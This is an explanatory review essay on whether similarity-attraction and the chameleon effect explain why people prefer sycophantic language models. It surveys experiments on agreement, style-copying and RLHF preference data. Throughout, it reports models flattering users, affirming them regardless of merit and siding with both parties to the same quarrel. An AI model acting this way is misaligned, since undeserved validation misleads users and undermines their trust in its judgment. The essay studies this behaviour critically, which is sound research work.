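# Similarity-attraction and the chameleon effect as explanations of why people like sycophantic language models

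## What the explanation is meant to explain

Similarity-attraction and the chameleon effect are two findings from social psychology. Similarity-attraction, which the psychologist Donn Byrne established, is the tendency to like people more the more similar they are to oneself, above all in attitudes. The chameleon effect takes its name from a 1999 paper by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh. People unintentionally copy the mannerisms of those they are with, and they come to like a partner who subtly copies theirs. Both findings are about how people respond to other people, but together they suggest an explanation for why many users of language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, prefer models that agree with them and talk the way they do.

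AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. A model that confirms a user's correct sum is not being sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

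That standard is harder to apply to personal advice, where there is often no right answer to check against. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models would side with both parties to the same quarrel. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose those whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, retell each quarrel from the other party's side, which gave them 1,591 pairs of stories. The 11 models tested told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The models were agreeing with whoever was asking in those cases, not applying different moral outlooks, since any outlook would favour one side.

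### Agreement, copying and praise

Similarity-attraction and the chameleon effect explain only some of the ways a reply can please a user. Suppose a user types, "gonna quit my job monday n live off savings til the novels done, offices are soul death lol".

The model might reply, "Quitting on Monday is the right decision. Office work is deadening, and this is what savings are for." It shares the user's opinion but writes in a very different style.

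Another reply is "lol fair but monday?? id check how many months the savings cover first". It copies the user's style, including the missing apostrophe, but disagrees about the plan.

A third is "It takes courage to write a novel, and you clearly have it. I would still keep the job until you have a full draft." This reply praises the user without agreeing with them or copying them.

Real replies mix these freely, which is one reason people lump them together. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, define sycophancy as a broad class of mirroring behaviours, and they list excessive compliments, enthusiastic agreement and the subconscious copying of conversation style side by side. On that wide definition all three replies could qualify. On the narrower one, the reply full of "lol" is not sycophantic at all, because it gives the user a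 sensible warning. (The vocabulary can mislead here. What Cheng and colleagues call "mimicry sycophancy" is a model's repeating a mistake from the user's message, which is a kind of agreement and has nothing to do with style.)

Byrne's finding could help explain why people like replies that share their opinions, and Chartrand and Bargh's why they like replies that copy their style. Neither finding is about praise. People can enjoy a compliment from someone unlike them, so even if both findings applied perfectly to language models, they would not fully explain the appeal of a flattering model.

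### How people's judgments enter training

People's liking for a response can make models more sycophantic only if it influences training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a language model that has already learned to continue text. They then collect preference data, records of which of two or more responses a person judged better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine two such datasets. On Chatbot Arena, an open platform, users vote between two responses, usually from different models. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Developers use such records to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes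 high-scoring responses more likely. A vote usually records the choice but not the reason for it, so the reward model receives the same data whether a person picked a reply because it was accurate or because it was pleasant to read.

### The preference itself

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people choose sycophantic models. In the last of its five studies, 500 adults in the United States each described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then discussed it for three turns with each of three chatbots, labeled only Models A, B and C. The sycophantic model affirmed the participant's views, the neutral model offered several perspectives, and the third model questioned the participant's reasoning and raised counterarguments. When asked which model they would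 most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the models made a detectable difference.

People who picked the sycophantic model were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging model to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging model more often said that it gave the most objective advice. An earlier study of 391 people in the same paper found a similar pattern. Participants rated a sycophantic model well above a neutral one for emotional support and esteem, but about level with it for practical information.

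The appeal seems to last beyond first impressions. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people talk to one assigned model over three weeks, and those with the sycophantic model kept reporting that they felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. The feeling of being understood grew over the period, even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so the 54.6% result is about agreement and gives little reason to think that people enjoy having their style copied. The sycophantic model affirmed participants' views whether or not those views deserved it. Nobody checked whether the participants were right, so some of the agreement they liked may have been warranted.

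Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study something closer to sycophancy in the strict sense. They ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post about a quarrel in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either backed the writer or sided with the forum. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past in an eight-turn live chat. In an earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable,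 justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

Sycophantic replies earned higher ratings on every measure. The table gives the estimated gain in points, on scales that run up to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
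| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

These gains are modest. Quality ratings rose by roughly 9 to 15%. In the live chat and the experiment on tone, both kinds of trust rose by 6 to 9%, and people rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Still, in the two experiments with imagined quarrels, participants favored a reply that contradicted the forum's verdict, so it is hard to describe the reply's agreement with them as warranted.

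The weak point is that the sycophantic reply was compared with one that told people they had behaved badly. Participants who rated the critical reply lower may have disliked being criticized more than they liked being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues helps address this problem, since more people picked the sycophantic model than the neutral and challenging ones combined.

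Surprisingly, a warm, human-like tone had no reliable effect on quality ratings or on the wish to return. Its one clear effect was to reduce how much agreement raised perceived integrity. None of these experiments varied how closely a reply matched the participant's own way of writing, which is a separate matter from warmth. So there is decent evidence that people prefer agreement, but these two papers do not test whether they prefer replies that copy their style.

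The preference is also far from universal. Over 45% of participants in the choice experiment chose one of the other two models. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which draws on users' own accounts, describes people who notice the flattery, resent it as manipulation and afterwards use the chatbot only for practical tasks. An explanation of why people like sycophantic models has to allow for people who dislike them.

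### The explanation as four premises

Spelled out, the explanation from social psychology is a chain:

1. People like those who resemble them or copy them.
2. They respond to language models in the same way.
3. This liking shows in the judgments that developers use for training.
4. Training on those judgments makes models agree with users and mirror them more.

The explanation starts from the premise that people like those who resemble them (Byrne) or copy them (Chartrand and Bargh). Several recent papers extend this premise to machines. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) applies similarity-attraction by name to chatbots that share their users' opinions. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues) makes a similar case for chatbots that imitate a user's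 personality.

In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) apply the chameleon effect to the behaviour of language models. Citing Chartrand and Bargh, they predict that models will adapt to users, reasoning that the text models learn from is full of people adapting to one another. They do not test whether users like models for adapting.

The two premises about training come from machine-learning research rather than from Byrne's work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that people are more likely to prefer a response when it matches the user's views, and that optimising a model against such preferences sometimes trades truthfulness for sycophancy. The idea has since spread beyond specialists, and some of the users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* blame human evaluators who reward validation. Both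 premises have been questioned. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find only a weak preference for agreement in real preference data. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) suggests that models learn to copy style from their initial training on text, where a document tends to stay in one style throughout. In that case, human feedback may have little to do with the copying.

No work found so far argues the whole chain from both psychological findings. Eder and colleagues come closest. They test similarity-attraction with a chatbot and mention as background that RLHF gives models an incentive to agree, but they don't cover the chameleon effect or trace how users' liking affects training. The chain combines claims from separate literatures, and evidence for one premise doesn't necessarily support the next.

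The links in this explanation can also hold for reasons unrelated to resemblance. Cheng and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which users reward validation and training then supplies more of it, but they attribute it to self-image. People want to keep thinking of themselves as generous and honourable, and they seek out whoever helps them do so. Someone who believes a claim may also judge a reply that confirms it to be more accurate, and vote for it without liking the model any better. In either case, training would push models towards agreement without similarity-attraction playing any part.

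## Similarity-attraction: do people like a model that shares their opinions?

Byrne published the experiment behind similarity-attraction in 1961. He had students fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes, and later showed each of them the same questionnaire with answers he had made up and attributed to another student. These answers either agreed or disagreed with the participant's own. Participants rated the stranger as much more likeable when the answers agreed with theirs.

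The rating form, the Interpersonal Judgment Scale, has six questions. Four ask how intelligent, well informed, moral and well adjusted the stranger seems. The other two ask how much the participant would like the stranger and would enjoy working with them. Each answer runs from 1 to 7, and the last two add up to a liking score between 2 and 14. In *When similars do not attract*, Aron, Steele and colleagues describe the other four questions as fillers that make the form look like a general assessment of a person.

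The experimenter writes the stranger's answers, and so can easily vary how much the stranger agrees with the participant. Condon (1977), in *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity–Attraction Relationship*, used a typical version of this design. Students answered twelve attitude questions. Two days later, Condon told them he was studying how accurately people judge one another from limited information. He gave each student a set of answers, supposedly from a stranger, that matched the student's own on all twelve questions, eight, four or none.

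Byrne and Gerald Clore, who also presented strangers' opinions on audio and video tape, reported in 1966 that liking rises in a straight line with agreement:

Y = 6.74X + 5.06

Y is the liking score and X is the proportion of attitudes the two people share. The expected score is about 6.4 if they agree on a fifth of the topics (X = 0.2) and about 10.5 if they agree on four fifths. Complete disagreement gives 5.1 and complete agreement 11.8, so the line never reaches either end of the scale. The formula doesn't include whether the shared opinions are correct, so a model that gave in to the user on every point would push X to 1, however wrong the user was.

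Byrne argued that agreement is rewarding because people cannot check most of their opinions directly, so they take other people's agreement as a sign that they have understood the world correctly. Agreement satisfies what Byrne and Clore called "a learned drive to be logical" and to predict events, and people come to associate the good feeling with the person who agreed. Finkel and Baumeister (2009), in *Attraction and Rejection*, count this among the reinforcement theories of attraction. Some of these theories do not require the other person to have caused the reward. For instance, people in a hot or crowded room like a stranger less than people in a comfortable one do.

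If Byrne was right, the agreement might not have to come from a human being, but it should still have to be informative. A user who has noticed that a chatbot agrees with everybody has little reason to feel that it has confirmed their opinions.

### Agreement or approval

Elliot Aronson and Philip Worchel suspected instead that people like those who agree with them because they expect those people to like them back. In their 1966 experiment, each participant met face to face with another student who was secretly working for the experimenters. The student agreed with the participant on either 71% or 29% of the topics, and gave either a favourable or an unfavourable opinion of the participant. That opinion affected how much the participant liked the student, but the amount of agreement had no detectable effect.

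Byrne and Griffitt (1966), in *Similarity versus liking*, replied that the two levels of agreement were too close together. Under Byrne's formula, raising agreement from 29% to 71% should add about 2.8 points of liking, compared with 6.7 for going from no agreement to complete agreement. They repeated the face-to-face experiment with a wider range, and this time both agreement and personal evaluation affected liking. But an earlier experiment by Byrne and Rhamey had already found that a personal evaluation counted three times as much as agreement on a topic, and the same weights fitted the face-to-face results.

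Condon thought that agreement itself mattered even less. He asked 226 students how much they liked the stranger and how much they expected the stranger to like them. Expected liking explained 43% of the variation in liking, and agreement explained only 3% after he controlled for expected liking. But the students answered both questions in one sitting, so the figures cannot show which feeling came first. Students who liked the stranger may have assumed that the stranger would like them too.

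The dispute matters for sycophancy because a sycophantic reply usually combines agreement with approval. "You're right to be angry with her" endorses the user's opinion and approves of their behavior. People who prefer that reply to a critical one may be responding mainly to the approval, and Byrne's three-to-one weighting is a reason to suspect so. Finkel and Baumeister report that people like those who ingratiate themselves, especially when they are the ones being flattered, regardless of their self-esteem.

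However, people seem to like flatterers less than those who praise them accurately. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (1969), each participant received four evaluations, covering every combination of favourable or unfavourable and accurate or inaccurate. Participants preferred favourable evaluators to unfavourable ones, and accurate evaluators to inaccurate ones. Deserved praise should therefore please users more than undeserved praise.

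Expected liking may not work with a chatbot. Condon thought people value being liked because someone who likes them may go on to give them company, help or a better opinion of themselves. A chatbot offers much the same help to everyone. If users understand that, its apparent approval should matter less to them than a person's, and any remaining effect of agreement would favour Byrne's explanation over Condon's.

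### After people start talking

Byrne's participants usually knew nothing about the stranger except a list of opinions. In *Is Actual Similarity Necessary for Attraction?* (2008), Montoya, Horton and Kirchner combined 313 laboratory and field studies to see how far the finding extends. The average correlation between actual similarity and attraction was 0.47, which is large for social psychology. The effect was strongest when the two people never interacted, weaker after a short interaction, and not significant in existing relationships. Believing that the other person was similar was associated with liking them in all three settings. That may be because similarity makes people like each other, or because friends overestimate how much they have in common.

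The communication researcher Michael Sunnafrank argued that Byrne's method had produced much of the effect. People who meet in real life seldom begin by exchanging views on a dozen controversial issues. They make small talk, usually pleasant, and disagreements come out later if at all. In an experiment he published with Gerald Miller in 1981, people who had not yet spoken preferred a partner with similar attitudes, but after a brief getting-acquainted conversation, people liked similar and dissimilar partners about equally.

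Aron and colleagues studied the effect of shared interests in 77 students, some of whom were told that a computer program had picked a stranger as the person they were most likely to get along with. Students who weren't told this gave a stranger with similar interests 6.50 out of 9 and one with different interests 5.68. Those who were told gave 6.23 and 6.29. The result is fragile because it was clear only among the 20 men. Still, it fits the idea that people value similarity partly as a sign that they will get along with someone. Chatbots are polite to nearly everybody, so their users hardly need such a sign.

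All this suggests a smaller effect for chatbots than Byrne found for strangers described on paper. But many people start a conversation with a chatbot by stating the opinion they want to discuss. No small talk comes first to soften a disagreement, so Sunnafrank's argument is much weaker in these conversations.

### Chatbots that share an opinion

Signs that similarity-attraction extends to machines appeared well before language models. Castiello and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Moon and Nass in which people felt more attracted to computers whose pre-written responses matched the person's own dominant or submissive manner. Eder and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the effect holds for shared opinions, using GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

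The researchers recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and measured each person's opinion on one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, animal research, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Each participant then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random and independently made it either extroverted or introverted.

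People gave better ratings to a chatbot that shared their opinion. The standardised coefficients were 0.218 for trust, 0.19 for competence and 0.156 for satisfaction. A coefficient of 0.2 means that the rating rises by a fifth of a standard deviation when the match in opinion rises by one standard deviation. For someone one point above neutral on the opinion scale, which runs from −2 to +2, the fitted model predicts a competence rating of about 4.1 out of 5 for a chatbot that agrees and about 3.7 for one that disagrees. The predicted trust ratings are about 3.7 and 3.2.

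The differences are real but small. The participant's opinion, the chatbot's side and the match between the two together accounted for only 3 to 5% of the variation in the ratings, so people's trust in a chatbot and enjoyment of talking to it depended mostly on other things.

Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the result. But random assignment does not separate the effect of agreement from that of approval. In a sample conversation that Eder and colleagues print, the agreeing chatbot responds to the user's points with "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!", while in another the disagreeing chatbot concedes a point and then objects. The agreeing chatbot in the sample was also playing an extrovert, which probably explains some of its enthusiasm. A chatbot that argued for the user's side without congratulating the user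 might have done less well.

### Chatbots that share a personality

Shared personality did not raise ratings in the same experiment. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts rated the introverted one lower than extroverts did on trust, competence, warmth and satisfaction. Eder and colleagues suggest that an introvert who has to keep a conversation going may prefer a partner who contributes more to it. They also suggest that people may have become used to outgoing chatbots.

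Castiello and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their third experiment, 100 people filled in a questionnaire measuring their openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1. One had instructions to write like a person with the participant's own scores, and the other like a person with those scores reversed, so a talkative, trusting participant also chatted with a reserved, suspicious chatbot. Sixty-four percent of participants felt closer to the chatbot that mirrored them, and the average difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d = 0.57).

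| | Eder and colleagues | Castiello and colleagues, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000, each with one chatbot | 100, each with two chatbots |
| Conversation | Debate on a set topic, 3 to 5 minutes | Friendly chat, 24 turns |
| Personality | Extroversion only, set at random | Five traits, copied or reversed |
| Main ratings | Trust, competence, warmth, satisfaction | Closeness, including felt similarity |
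| Effect of a match | None, or slightly negative | Greater closeness |

The second design was much more likely to detect an effect of similarity. Participants could compare a copy of themselves with their exact opposite, and two of the six questions in the closeness score were about whether the chatbot seemed similar or different. Someone could therefore raise the score merely by noticing the resemblance. That doesn't explain the whole result, because people were also more willing to chat with the mirroring version again.

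A bigger problem is that the mirroring chatbot wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones. The gap in positive messages (d = 1) was larger than the gap in closeness. This is probably because many participants had pleasant personalities, so a chatbot with the reverse personality was unpleasant. The preference for the mirroring chatbot was strongest among highly agreeable people, for whom the other chatbot was highly disagreeable. Some of the 64% may have cared more about the chatbot being pleasant than about it being similar to them.

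But pleasantness cannot explain the results of their first experiment, in which participants talked to one chatbot that wrote like an anxious person and another that did not. On average, they felt closer to the calm one. But the more anxious a participant was, the closer they felt to the anxious chatbot, even though it wrote far more negative messages. This is better evidence that some people respond to similarity itself, although the experiment had only 89 participants and anxiety may evoke sympathy as well as recognition.

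The two papers' findings on extroversion differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the second experiment by Castiello and colleagues, extroverts felt closer than introverts did to an extroverted chatbot, but introverts felt no closer than extroverts did to an introverted one. Neither paper found that introverts especially liked an introverted chatbot. Research on people gives no strong reason to expect this either, since Aron and colleagues describe the evidence for similarity-attraction in personality as neither strong nor consistent. The evidence for similarity-attraction in opinions is stronger, and sycophantic models mostly adapt their opinions.

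### Liking the model or thinking it correct

Liking may play no part in the opinion result if participants thought that the chatbot that agreed with them was correct. Someone who believes that the rich should pay more tax will then rate a chatbot that argues for higher taxes as more competent, and may trust it more for the same reason.

The ratings of persuasiveness support this reading. Participants thought that a chatbot on their own side argued more convincingly, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one on the other side. They seem to have judged the arguments partly by whether they agreed with the conclusions. The coefficients for trust and competence also fit this reading, since they were somewhat higher than the one for satisfaction, the closest of the three to liking, but the differences are small.

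Warmth is harder to explain this way, because being right about taxes doesn't make a chatbot kind. Eder and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot was kind, friendly, warm and sociable, and these ratings rose with agreement about as steeply as trust did. Participants may have given the agreeing chatbot higher ratings because they liked it for agreeing, or because it did treat them more kindly.

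Byrne's experiments had the same ambiguity. The filler questions on his scale asked about intelligence and knowledge, and participants also rated strangers who agreed with them higher on those. Smith, Meadow and Sisk had people judge someone's performance on a task unrelated to the shared attitudes. People rated an identical performance higher when the performer agreed with them. Thinking the performer was right about the original issues would not justify the higher rating. It seems more likely that liking the performer influenced their judgment, though they might also have assumed that anyone with sensible opinions is generally capable.

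The rival explanation is probably most plausible for facts and politics, where people believe that there is a correct answer and that they have it. It fits personal advice less well, since the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. It also cannot explain the effect of shared interests that Aron and colleagues found between people who had no other information, because a taste in music cannot be right or wrong. A comparable experiment with a chatbot would give it the user's tastes without changing its manner.

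## The chameleon effect: do people like a model that copies their style?

Copying a user's writing style doesn't make a model more likely to be right. So if users prefer replies in their own style, the reason can't be that they think the model is correct, though that may be why they prefer a model that shares their opinions.

The best-known evidence that people like those who copy them comes from *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999). In each of its three experiments, a psychology student and a stranger, who was really one of the researchers' assistants, took turns describing magazine photographs. Only one experiment tested whether people like a partner who copies them. The other two studied when people copy and who does it most.

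### Three experiments with photographs

To find out whether people copy strangers without meaning to, Chartrand and Bargh had 35 students work with two assistants in turn. One assistant kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot. Only one of them smiled. The students smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling assistant and 0.36 times with the other. They also rubbed their faces more with the assistant who did so and shook their feet more with the one who did that, although the difference in foot-shaking was not quite statistically significant on its own (p = 0.06). They copied these movements about as much with the unsmiling assistant as with the smiling one, which suggests that they weren't trying to make a friend. When asked afterwards what they had noticed about the assistants, none of the students mentioned the face-rubbing or the foot-shaking.

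In the experiment on liking, an assistant mirrored the posture and movements of each of 37 students throughout a 15-minute session. With another 35 students, the assistant sat in a relaxed position with both feet on the floor. On nine-point scales, the students who were copied rated the assistant's likeability at 6.62 on average and the smoothness of the conversation at 6.76, compared with 5.91 and 6.02 in the other group. Judges who watched recordings of 22 sessions found no significant difference in how friendly the assistants were or how much they smiled. Only one of the 37 students noticed that the assistant was sitting the same way, and it seemed normal to her.

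In the last experiment, 50 students sat with an assistant who both rubbed her face and shook her foot. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about taking other people's point of view rubbed their faces 1.30 times a minute, compared with 0.85 for the rest, and shook their feet 0.40 times a minute, against 0.29. The paper's abstract calls these students empathic, but a separate score for sympathy and concern made no difference. Every student saw both mannerisms, so people who consider other viewpoints may simply fidget more.

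### Why people copy, and why others like it

Chartrand and Bargh attribute the copying to what they call the perception-behaviour link. To recognise that someone is rubbing their face, a person draws on a mental representation of face-rubbing, and this activates the representation that guides the person's own movements. Seeing the action therefore makes the person slightly more likely to do it, without intending to. This would also explain the questionnaire result, since people who attend closely to their partner perceive more of what the partner does.

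The link is probably only part of the explanation. *Using nonconscious behavioral mimicry to create affiliation and rapport* (2003) reports that people copy more when they have the goal of getting on with their partner, and after failing to get on with someone.

The perception-behaviour link concerns the person who copies. In a conversation with a chatbot, the model copies the user's style, so the link cannot explain why the user likes the model. Xing and colleagues used this half of the finding when they predicted that models would adapt to users. Only the other half, the experiment on liking, can help explain a model's appeal.

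The assistants in that experiment copied the students because the researchers had told them to, and the students liked them for it anyway. So the copier apparently doesn't have to copy spontaneously or feel any warmth, which makes the experiment easier to apply to machines.

Chartrand and Bargh suggest that being copied is pleasant because people get along more smoothly when they have things in common, even mannerisms. They also cite earlier researchers who thought that copying someone conveys the message "I am like you". If that is right, liking someone who copies you is a form of similarity-attraction.

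### Copying compared with sitting still

The assistants who did not copy also hardly moved, and people may find a motionless partner odd. *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* (Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility with 538 people in Poland, mostly students. A psychology student, behaving in one of five ways, interviewed each person for seven minutes. Participants then rated how much they liked the interviewer from 1 to 7.

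| What the interviewer did | Participants | Median liking |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the participant's movements | 235 | 5.86 |
| Moved naturally, with no instructions | 74 | 5.71 |
| Moved at random | 81 | 5.71 |
| Snapped their fingers and twirled a pen | 72 | 5.43 |
| Sat still | 76 | 4.79 |

People liked interviewers who copied them more than interviewers who sat still or fidgeted repetitively, but not significantly more than those who moved at random or naturally. The comparison with natural movement is weak because a different pair of students did all of those interviews and may have copied people without realising it. The comparison with random movement doesn't have that problem, and it suggests that much of what Chartrand and Bargh found was dislike of a partner who barely moved.

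Earlier research is more favourable to copying. Trzmielewska and colleagues combined 18 earlier results and found a large average effect on liking (d = 0.85), though the results varied widely between studies. The simple average of the effects they list is about 1.0 where the comparison partner sat still and about 0.6 where the partner moved. An effect of 0.6 is still respectable, but three of the seven results behind it were not statistically significant.

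A chatbot that doesn't copy its user's style still answers every message and responds to what the user said, so it is more like the interviewers who moved naturally than like a motionless partner. If the Polish result is right, also copying the user's style may add very little.

### Virtual characters

Computer-generated characters allow a fairer comparison, because a character that doesn't copy can still move like a person. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee had a character in virtual reality argue for a policy while either repeating the listener's head movements four seconds late or replaying the head movements of an earlier participant. Listeners found the copying character more persuasive and rated it more positively. The researchers excluded the eight of 69 participants who noticed the copying.

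Hale and Hamilton (2016) found less support for the chameleon effect in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*. In their first study, 50 people described photographs with two virtual characters, one of which copied their head and upper-body movements after one or three seconds. People felt more rapport with the copying character, but the evidence was weak because the data were only about three times as likely if copying had an effect as if it had none. Copying made no significant difference to trust, the smoothness of the conversation or how similar the character seemed.

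Hale and Hamilton then ran a second study with 40 people and published their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often people followed a character's advice in a maze. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the one in the first study.

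*Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023) reviewed seven papers of this kind and found positive results in three, mixed results in two and no effect in two. It suggests that virtual characters may not yet be convincing enough for copying to work, or that many of the positive findings with human copiers may be false. Either explanation would weaken the case that people like chatbots that copy them.

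One of the mixed results came from a robot that copied people's head movements. People responded well to it when it also praised them, but copying alone made no clear difference. If a flattering chatbot happens to write like its user, researchers could similarly mistake the effect of the flattery for an effect of the copying.

### From gestures to writing

Whether any of this applies to text depends on why people like someone who copies them, and Wicher and colleagues describe three possible reasons. One is that the brain has a special mechanism for matching movements. Some findings fit this explanation. For example, *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* reports that copying has negative social consequences when the copier answers a right-hand movement with the right hand instead of mirroring it with the left. Text has no movements to match, so such a mechanism would give no reason to expect people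 to like a chatbot that copies their style.

Another possibility is that people are always learning who is like them, and use gestures, tastes and opinions as evidence. Writing style could easily be evidence too. Wicher and colleagues consider this explanation the most promising.

People may also simply enjoy predictable responses to what they do. In an experiment by Catmur and Heyes, people lifted a hand or a foot and then saw a hand or foot move on a screen. They enjoyed the task more when the screen responded every time than when it responded half the time, whether or not the limb on screen matched the one they had lifted. If so, any chatbot that reliably answers its user already provides most of the pleasure, whatever its writing style.

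The usual measure of copying in text is language style matching. It compares how often two people use function words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which writers choose with little thought and which have little to do with the topic. For each kind of word, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the percentages of each person's words that are of that kind. If articles make up 8% of one person's words and 6% of the other's, the score for articles is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. The overall score is the average across the different kinds of word. It largely ignores the most conspicuous features of a person's style, such as slang and missing apostrophes, so a chatbot that adds "lol" to every reply because its user does may hardly raise it.

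*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) summarises research that links high scores between people to rapport, mutual understanding, group cohesion and stable relationships. These are correlations, and people who already get on may come to write alike. Similar correlations can also be negative. Chartrand and Bargh cite research in which people talking to each other reported more rapport when their postures matched, while strangers in a waiting room reported less.

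### A chatbot that adapts its style

Brandt and Wang tested style matching in a preregistered experiment with 162 adults in the United States. Each participant chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. For half of the participants, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, before each reply, a program counted the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the counts into an instruction for the chatbot, such as to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone.

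Participants were more satisfied with the fixed chatbot than with the adaptive one (d = 0.35), the opposite of what Brandt and Wang expected. They also found the fixed chatbot more personal and more human-like. They even thought it had adapted to them more, rating it 4.14 out of 5 on this, compared with 3.74 for the adaptive chatbot (d = 0.48). The two chatbots did not differ significantly in trust or in rapport, the measure closest to liking.

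Brandt and Wang's explanation is that the adaptive chatbot seemed incoherent. Its instructions could change with every message, so it may have sounded casual in one reply and formal in the next, and users may have felt that they were not talking to one consistent character. This fits Castiello and colleagues' experiment, where the personality-matched chatbots kept one character throughout and people did feel closer to them. But Brandt and Wang arrived at their explanation after seeing the results and did not test it directly.

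The experiment is also weaker evidence about copying than it seems, because the two chatbots matched their users' style equally well on average. They differed only in that matching declined over the conversation with the fixed chatbot and held steadier with the adaptive one. The averages were probably equal because language models pick up a user's style without being told to, as *Do language models accommodate their users?* suggests. If so, the "fixed" chatbot was adapting too, and more smoothly than the adaptive one, which received a new instruction before every reply. Participants who thought the fixed chatbot had adapted to them may have been partly right.

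The result is good evidence against one crude way of adapting a chatbot's style, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to a chatbot that writes like them, because no participant talked to one whose style was clearly different from their own. Brandt and Wang cite earlier studies in which chatbots that aligned with their users' language made tasks feel less demanding or seemed more trustworthy, though the gain in trust was mainly among users with a considerate, less involved way of talking.

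### When users notice

In most experiments on copying, hardly any participants realise that they are being copied, and researchers usually exclude those who do. Hale and Hamilton found that one person in 26 noticed when the character copied them after three seconds, but 11 out of 36 noticed when the delay was one second. Excluding these people makes sense for studying an unconscious effect, but the results then describe only people who were unaware of the copying. Wicher and colleagues conclude that people dislike a copier once they notice the copying, yet they know of only one experiment that tested this directly for body movements.

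Copying may be easier to spot in text, because the user's message stays on the screen above the reply and anyone can compare the two. Users probably still won't notice copied function words, but they may notice copied slang, emoji and odd punctuation. A chatbot instructed to match its user's tone, as ChatGPT has been, may well copy these conspicuous features first.

The closest evidence on how users react to an accommodating chatbot is about agreement with their opinions. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either moved to the participant's side or kept presenting both sides, and it either complimented the participant or kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity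 on a seven-point scale by saying whether it felt artificial, insincere or eager to please.

| | Moved to the user's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |

When a chatbot shifted to agree with people, they found the neutral one more authentic and the complimentary one less so. Sun and Wang's statistical model suggests that this in turn made people trust the neutral chatbot more and the complimentary one less, but this is an indirect estimate of how agreement affects trust, through perceived authenticity. The effect on authenticity was small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

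But compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which in the same model raised trust. With either tone, a chatbot that agreed provoked less annoyance and fault-finding than one that kept giving both sides.

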